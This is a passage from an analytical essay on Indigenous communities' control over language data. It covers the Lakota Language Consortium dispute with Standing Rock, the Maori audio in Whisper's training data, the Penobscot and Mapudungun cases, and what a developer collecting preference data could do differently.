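Payment may also pressure poor people into accepting work they would otherwise refuse. Several of the workers TIME met had debts from a relative's illness, and one could earn more from Karya in an hour than in a day in the fields. Lower pay would not make them freer to refuse, since they would have the same debts and less money. It would help more if the organiser refused harmful work on everyone's behalf, as Karya did when it rejected four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed workers to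 traumatic material. A project can also promise that raters who withdraw their data will keep their wages, so that the fear of losing money doesn't stop them from withdrawing.

Money can divide a community as well. In the Havasupai settlement, 41 people shared $700,000, although researchers had taken blood from more than 200. An Oravi project would face the same resentment over who counted as a contributor and whether emigrants should share in the fund. The council can reduce this resentment, but not remove it, by publishing the rules before work starts, when nobody yet knows who will gain. A small payment to everyone may cause less trouble than a large one to a few.

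The rewards tend to go first to people who are already well connected. When Karya opened its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now works through local charities, which give access codes to poorer and marginalised people, and by January 2026 women made up 58% of its workers. The charities decide who gets the work, which is better than leaving it to whoever hears first, but still allows someone in the village to give it out as a favour.

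The last objection is that money distracts from control, which matters more. Karya's average of $22 per registered worker supports this view, because sums that small will not change who holds power over a language. If the police used a model to read activists' messages, a $120 royalty would be no compensation, whereas a council with a real say in the contract might have prevented that use.

But exercising control takes time and money. The health organisations that shaped Samiksha received nothing for their time, and a council that meets every month to examine requests needs an office and somebody to answer letters. Chandrika, whose family was repaying a medical loan, would also find it harder to rank control above cash than people with salaries do. The Oravi council would probably do best to insist on prompt hourly pay for the raters and control over later uses, and to include its own running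 costs in the fee. If it had to concede something, it could give up the royalty, which might never pay anything.

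## Disputes between communities and language projects

The Oravi council can settle its terms before anyone collects judgements. In most real disputes, people learned the terms years after they supplied the material, or discovered that nobody had asked their permission.

### The Lakota recordings

Jan Ullrich, a Czech linguist, and Wilhelm Meya, from Austria, founded the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that makes dictionaries, textbooks and apps for learning Lakota. Schafer (2024), a reporter for the Native American news outlet ICT, writes that Ullrich began working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, an elder of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe in North and South Dakota. She and other elders helped him develop the first dictionary, and the tribe initially saw the project as a way to revive the language.

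The elders signed releases and received up to $50 an hour. Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes a release from July 2007, in which the speaker acknowledges payment and gives the consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use and publish the recordings "in all current or future formats". The permission covers any lawful purpose and extends to anyone the consortium authorises.

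A speaker who signed the release in 2007 probably pictured a book or a CD. Its wording would also seem to let the consortium license the recordings to a company that builds synthetic voices, though the consortium is not known to have done so. Like the forms that data vendors use today, the release is clear about payment and permits almost any use of the recordings.

After Delores Taken Alive died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, who teaches Lakota at a high school on the reservation, asked for every recording of her he could find. The tribal radio station gave him its recordings. He says Ullrich told him that the consortium could not share its recordings without a grant. To him, it sounded as though he needed money to hear his grandmother, though the grant may have been meant to cover staff time.

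The consortium also put a recording of her on YouTube. In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, Ray Taken Alive recalls asking it to check with his father, who administered her estate, before sharing such material. The consortium replied, "We have permission from Delores herself." It probably had legal permission. But the researchers who built the Mohawk speech corpus, though not legally required to, left out the voices of the dead when community members asked.

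In January 2021 Taken Alive used a lesson from the consortium's grammar book to make an exercise on Memrise, a language-learning app. Memrise deleted it after receiving a copyright notice. He later described this to Schafer as being told that a Lakota person can't speak Lakota. The notice was narrower, because copyright covers the book and not the language, and he acknowledges using the book. Still, his grandmother was one of the book's main sources. In a statement in Censored News (2023), a blog that strongly supports his side, he says the consortium has accused him of infringement twice.

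He then looked up the consortium's tax filings. From 2014 to 2018 it took in $1,346,447 from sales, classes and services. This is income before costs, so it does not show that anyone grew rich. But Ullrich and Meya each received over $100,000 in 2018, while income per person in his county was $16,449. He wants companies that profit from the language to pay royalties to elders and communities. He took this idea, and the idea of guardianship instead of ownership, from a 2020 talk by Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media.

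Standing Rock's council banned Meya, Ullrich and the consortium from the reservation in May 2022. Its resolution also requires outside language projects to pay people fairly for their services.

### A complaint that half succeeded

In March 2023, Ullrich, Meya and Alex Fire Thunder, who is Oglala Lakota and was then the consortium's executive director, complained to South Dakota's ethics commission for teachers. They accused Ray Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, of a malicious campaign to defame them. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, who both kept their licences.

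The consortium's lawyers dispute the common view that this was a defeat for it. Taken Alive kept his job, but Bochetto & Lentz (2023) state that the commission found he had violated the code of ethics and would reprimand him publicly, as the complaint had requested. The minutes of the Professional Teachers Practices and Standards Commission (2023) for 27 June record a unanimous vote for a public reprimand. They do not name the teacher, but the date and result match the lawyers' account.

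The complaint matters more to other communities than the verdict, because the consortium responded to a critic of its data practices by complaining to the body that controls his livelihood. An Oravi rater who publicly criticised a vendor would have less protection than this critic, a schoolteacher backed by nine tribes, because the vendor could stop sending her work.

### Who speaks for Lakota

The consortium did not respond to Schafer's questions, but it can point to Native leadership in its defence. When Schafer wrote, every board member except Ullrich was Native. Fire Thunder was appointed director and Tipiziwin Tolman chair, which an announcement reproduced by the University of North Dakota describes as putting Lakota leadership "at the forefront". Sacheen Whitetail Cross has since replaced Fire Thunder, according to *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*,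 a page by the consortium's law firm, mctlaw. A sister organisation, The Language Conservancy (2025), announced that Indigenous people now fill its whole board and its executive posts.

Before the lawsuit, Tolman, who is also from Standing Rock, accused Ray Taken Alive of bullying people who do not share his beliefs (*My Journey, My Story*, 2023). The dispute therefore divides Lakota people from one another, not only from Europeans.

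Not all the tribes in the dispute oppose the consortium. The Oglala Sioux Tribe was the only tribe in South Dakota that did not write in support of the couple. It has backed the consortium in the past, and three schools on its Pine Ridge reservation work with the consortium. The other tribes' letters were about the couple's jobs, so they are weak evidence of what those tribes think about the data.

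Neither a Native board nor Oglala support gives the consortium Standing Rock's consent. Lakota directors may well make better decisions than the founders did, but they answer to the consortium, not the tribal council, and the consortium still holds the copyrights. Standing Rock's ban likewise does not bind Pine Ridge. A developer who wants Lakota preference data would need an agreement with each tribe, and one might agree while the other refuses.

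People also disagree about spelling. In *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, the artist Myles tells of a trickster who teaches each reservation a different way to write, then laughs as adults quarrel over spelling and fewer children speak the language. Ray Taken Alive writes in a system devised by Violet Catches, a first-language speaker, but says Apple's phones use the one the consortium popularised. A developer who collects Lakota fine-tuning examples in only one spelling system would teach the model to treat it as standard, unknowingly taking a side in the dispute.

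### Standing Rock goes to court

On 10 October 2024 the tribal council resolved to sue for the recordings of its citizens and any works derived from them. It brought the case in its own tribal court. Six of the seven claims are for breach of consultant agreements, and the seventh is based on the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015. The consortium asked the court on 15 May 2026 to dismiss all the claims, and no ruling seems to have been published since.

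The consortium argues that the contract claims were filed too late. Tribal law sets a six-year limit for "any civil action". Standing Rock relies on an old English rule that time limits do not apply to the king's claims, which American courts have extended to governments. The consortium replies that some states have abandoned the rule, and that elsewhere it protects a government acting for the public, not one enforcing an ordinary contract.

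If the court agrees, a community's claim could expire while the other party keeps selling what it collected. The Havasupai discovered the misuse of their blood more than a decade after researchers began taking it. A contract over Oravi judgements should therefore give the council a right to inspect how the developer uses them, and start any time limit when the council learns of a breach.

The seventh claim bears more directly on who owns a language. The code makes cultural resources on tribal land the property of the tribe and forbids selling, buying or receiving them on the reservation. Its definition lists buildings, graves and pottery, and says such resources "may include intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language". The consortium argues that the code cannot apply to anything done before 2015. It also argues that, under the tribe's reading, a Lakota person would need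 the council's permission to write down a traditional story and sell it, or to be paid for helping dub a film. It asks the court to apply the code to stories and recordings only if the tribe already owns them on some other basis.

Both readings of the code go too far. The tribe's reading would give the council power over the tribe's own artists. The consortium's would make the code nearly redundant, because a tribe can already protect recordings it owns. A rule that applied only to outsiders who acquire rights in bulk would avoid most of these problems, but the code as written covers both sellers and buyers.

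How the law is interpreted could affect annotation work at Standing Rock. Under the tribe's interpretation, a letter that a member wrote in Lakota as a fine-tuning example would probably count as a cultural resource, and a developer that bought it on the reservation would break the law. It is less certain that a member's choice between two answers, with nothing written, would count.

The consortium adds that in October 2022, five months after the ban, it sent the tribe all twelve recordings at issue, with a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use them. That is a real concession, but it is less than the consortium promised on its website, which Schafer quotes as saying that the tribes would permanently store and own "all data". A licence lets the tribe use the recordings but does not let it control what others do with them. The tribe is also asking for derived works, which would presumably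 include the dictionary.

Standing Rock can evidently look after such material. DELAMAN's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture Institute* describes an online hub of recordings and manuscripts that institutions around the country have returned in digital form, with experts from the community doing the cataloguing. (DELAMAN is a network of language archives.)

A law review note, *Speaking Authorship*, points out that the consortium registered the copyrights in its own name alone. It proposes that Congress presume a tribe to be joint author of any material that a non-Indigenous person makes to document or teach its language. In American law, each joint author can use and license the work without the other's consent, as long as they share the profits. Standing Rock could then print the grammar book itself and receive a share of any profits from licensing it, and nobody could use copyright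 to stop its teachers from quoting it. But the consortium could still license the book to an AI developer over the tribe's objection.

In the Lakota case, the elders gave individual consent that was formally valid, but neither the licence nor the custody arrangement protected them. The licence covered everything permanently, and an organisation held the only copies, so a grandson had to petition it.

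### Whisper and the Māori audio

OpenAI did not ask anyone to sign a release for the web audio used to train Whisper. About 0.2% of that audio, or 1,381 hours, was labelled as Māori. OpenAI acknowledges in its Whisper paper that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English speech that software had misidentified. Some of the audio labelled as Māori may also be in another language, but only someone with access to it could check.

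Papa Reo, Te Hiku Media's language technology project, raised the objection. Mahelona and colleagues noted that Whisper received little attention while commentators argued about image generators that copied artists' work. Their questions about who supplied the data and who had the right to build on it resembled the artists' complaint, but late-night television hosts did not discuss the Māori speakers' case.

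Mahelona and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper, the model they were criticising, on Māori and New Zealand English, which greatly reduced its word error rate. They nevertheless said they would not use such a model in production, because of the ethical problems and the possible harm to Indigenous languages. Their objection is more credible because they gave up something that worked. Refusing was easier for them than it would be for most communities, though, because they already had their own speech recogniser. If the Oravi clinic had no other way to transcribe patients' messages and refused on the same grounds, its patients would bear the consequences.

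Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori ethicist who drafted licences for tribes, described the objection in terms of property. "Data is like our land and natural resources," Taiuru told a reporter whose article the New Straits Times (2023) reprinted. The comparison helps explain the anger but fits the technology less well, because a copied recording, unlike land taken by settlers, remains in the archive. The community loses the power to decide what others build from the recording, and perhaps the chance to sell products based on it first.

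OpenAI does not appear to have replied in public. In the Hugging Face discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell began by asking for the model to be retrained without Māori. The nearest thing to an answer came from another user, who explained that OpenAI had scraped the Māori audio from the web like the rest of the audio, had kept the dataset private, and was the only party that could retrain the model.

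The user also suggested a workaround. Before Whisper transcribes audio, it predicts a marker for the language of the audio. Anyone running the model can force the probability of the Māori marker to zero, so that Whisper never selects Māori. As with other output filters, the next person who downloads the model can easily leave this one off. It would also take transcription away from Māori speakers while OpenAI kept whatever the model had learned from them.

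Mahelona joined the discussion and wrote that Te Hiku Media wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, but was not asking for the data itself. Mahelona also asked about FLEURS, a set of recordings in about a hundred languages. The reply was that native speakers had read translated sentences aloud, and that OpenAI had used the set to test Whisper, not to train it. Mahelona had wanted to know who read the Māori sentences and what they had agreed to, but the reply did not include this.

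OpenAI released a new version of Whisper in November 2023, trained partly on about four million hours of audio that the previous version had transcribed. Even if OpenAI had later removed the Māori recordings from its files, they would still have influenced the new model through the old one's transcripts.

The first failure in this case was that nobody sought consent. The questions that followed were about where the data came from, and OpenAI could have answered them easily without conceding that it needed permission.

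### The Penobscot dictionary and the Mapudungun menus

Frank Siebert, a doctor and self-taught linguist, began studying Penobscot, a language of Maine, in the 1930s. He worked on a dictionary for decades with the help of Penobscot speakers and assistants but never published it. After he died in 1998, his papers went to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. By then no fluent native speakers remained, so people who wanted to relearn their language depended on an archive several states away. Siebert was legally the author of the material.

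The failure was in custody of the record, because Siebert, rather than the Penobscot Nation, decided in his will where it would go. The speakers had not been tricked. Relations have since improved. The Nation, the society and the University of Maine have worked together on an edition of the dictionary, although the speakers who could have corrected wrong entries had already died. The society now consults tribes about culturally sensitive material.

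In 2006 Microsoft launched a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina. The company had worked with Chile's education ministry and a university in the south of the country, and it presented the software as a way to bring Mapuche people into the digital age. Mapuche leaders wrote to Bill Gates accusing Microsoft of intellectual piracy, and went to court. They objected that the ministry and the company had set up a committee on the project without consulting them. Their legal action does not seem to have led to a ruling against Microsoft, which is unsurprising given the limits of copyright.

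Some speakers must have agreed to help with Microsoft's Mapudungun translation, since it needed people who knew the language. But Microsoft treated permission from a ministry and a university as permission from the Mapuche, whom neither institution represented. The project also had to choose between competing alphabets, a decision that many Mapuche considered theirs.

The Microsoft dispute is the older dispute that most resembles a project to collect alignment data. Microsoft commissioned new text from willing speakers, found through respectable institutions, for a purpose most people would call helpful. The Amplify Initiative worked in much the same way, although it had no reason to approach the leaders of a single people for a language such as Swahili.

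### Disputes over language models

Complaints about language models are usually less specific. At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig ran a workshop whose title referred to the colonial grab on Māori data. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports Craig's warning that technology companies take Māori data, make money from it overseas, and sell it back to Māori as a service that can tell them about their own knowledge and genealogy. Craig compares this with how officials surveyed and mapped Māori land before taking it.

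Ray Taken Alive made nearly the same complaint about the Lakota textbooks, but he could point to a page, a price and a copyright notice. Craig names no model or dataset in Hill's report, so no company has to answer for any particular use. This is not a fair objection to the argument, because developers publish so little about their training data that outsiders can seldom tell which of them used a given tribe's records.

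Craig's remedy does not depend on catching people who misuse data. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, people are working out how to bring back data that others collected about their land and water, and how to "host it on our own whenua" (land). Craig planned a gathering there for December 2026. Bringing the data back could give the community a better archive than any company has and give developers a reason to ask for access, but it would not remove anything from existing models.

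Other disputes concern bad machine-generated text. Abenaki speakers in Quebec have complained about language books sold on Amazon that seemed to be AI-generated and taught words that do not exist. In 2025 Wikipedia decided to close its edition in Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic. The edition's administrator had found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of it, many using machine translation.

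Better consent would not have prevented these cases, because nobody took recordings or signed a misleading form. The bad text harms learners, who can't tell it from good text, and later models, because developers routinely train on Wikipedia. Somebody could just as easily generate 10,000 fine-tuning examples in Oravi and publish them under an open licence. The council would have nothing to withhold, so it could only publish a warning and, if it had kept some tests of its own, show developers how bad the examples were.

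### Comparing the cases

| Dispute | Material | Permission | What mainly failed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakota | Paid recordings of elders, and books based on them | Signed releases from speakers | Licence and custody | Ban in force; lawsuit pending |
| Penobscot | A linguist's notes and unpublished dictionary | Speakers' cooperation | Custody | The Nation and the archive cooperate |
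| Mapudungun | Newly translated software menus | A ministry and a university | Representation | No known ruling against Microsoft |
| Whisper | Audio scraped from the web | None from Māori bodies | Consent | No known public reply from OpenAI |
| Māori objections of 2026 | Knowledge and records in general | Disputed, with no single dataset named | Consent and benefit | Local efforts to bring data back |
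| AI-made Kalaallisut and Abenaki text | Machine-written articles and books | Nobody asked the communities | Representation and quality | Wikipedia edition to close |

The Lakota and Penobscot disputes were about material that speakers had knowingly given to someone they knew. The Whisper dispute was about scraped audio, and the Mapudungun dispute was about text that a company had commissioned. People who had worked with a linguist could at least name the person they were angry with. However, the Lakota speakers had signed releases, which gave the consortium a defence in court. OpenAI has no signed releases, so it lacks that defence.

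None of these disputes concerned preference data or red-teaming prompts, but the people who supply such data may still be dissatisfied. Ray Taken Alive found out what had happened because he recognised his grandmother's voice and her words in a book. An Oravi rater could not recognise her choices in a model's answers because they contain no wording to repeat, and she may not know which company bought them. Small languages also have very little of this data so far. A dispute could begin with a leaked contract, or with a dataset that a researcher finds online and traces to the valley, but it is unlikely to begin with someone using the model.

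Lessons from the recordings therefore apply best to the paperwork and the custody of the files. They apply less well to the harm, because a preference judgement reveals little about a family but may considerably affect how a model treats everyone.

### What a developer could have done differently

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 comparisons and 500 red-teaming prompts in Lakota. Before approaching any speaker, it would write to each tribal government, including those likely to disagree, and ask how they want to decide. Microsoft might have learned of the Mapuche leaders' objections this way while it could still change the plan. Standing Rock would probably refuse or insist on ownership, given what it is asking for in court. The developer could still work at Pine Ridge if the Oglala agreed, without calling the result a dataset for all Lakota.

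The release would list the permitted uses instead of allowing anything lawful, and it would let speakers reuse whatever they wrote. If the consortium had promised in one sentence never to bring a copyright claim against a community member for teaching the language, it would have prevented the quarrel over the Memrise lesson and given up very little. The form should name a relative or an institution to make decisions after the contributor's death.

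During collection, each contributor would get a copy of her own work the same week, and the tribe would get a copy of everything it had approved. Ray Taken Alive would then not have needed to ask anyone for a recording. Copies of comparison data would have to include both answers beside each choice, since a list of A's and B's means nothing without them. Copies of red-teaming prompts would need tighter security.

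The developer would also record each row's source, what the contributor agreed to and which spelling it uses. It could then answer questions like those Mahelona asked about Whisper in an afternoon. OpenAI could hardly have kept such a record for 680,000 hours of scraped audio, but a project that pays people for each judgement already has nearly all the information.

When somebody objects after training, the developer needs a person with the authority to reply and a deadline for doing so. Mahelona discussed Whisper with someone who had no access to the training data, and Ray Taken Alive's request for recordings of his grandmother's voice became a matter for lawyers. A prompt answer would not have given either of them everything they wanted. For example, OpenAI might have said that it would not retrain, and the consortium might have said that it needed a month to copy the tapes.

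Some of the conflict would remain even after all of these changes. Ray Taken Alive does not think an outside organisation should own anything made from Lakota, even if it asks first, while the consortium defends the right of individual Lakota to sell their work to whomever they like. Better forms can't resolve that disagreement, but a developer can leave speakers free to offer the same work to their own tribe by not buying exclusive rights.
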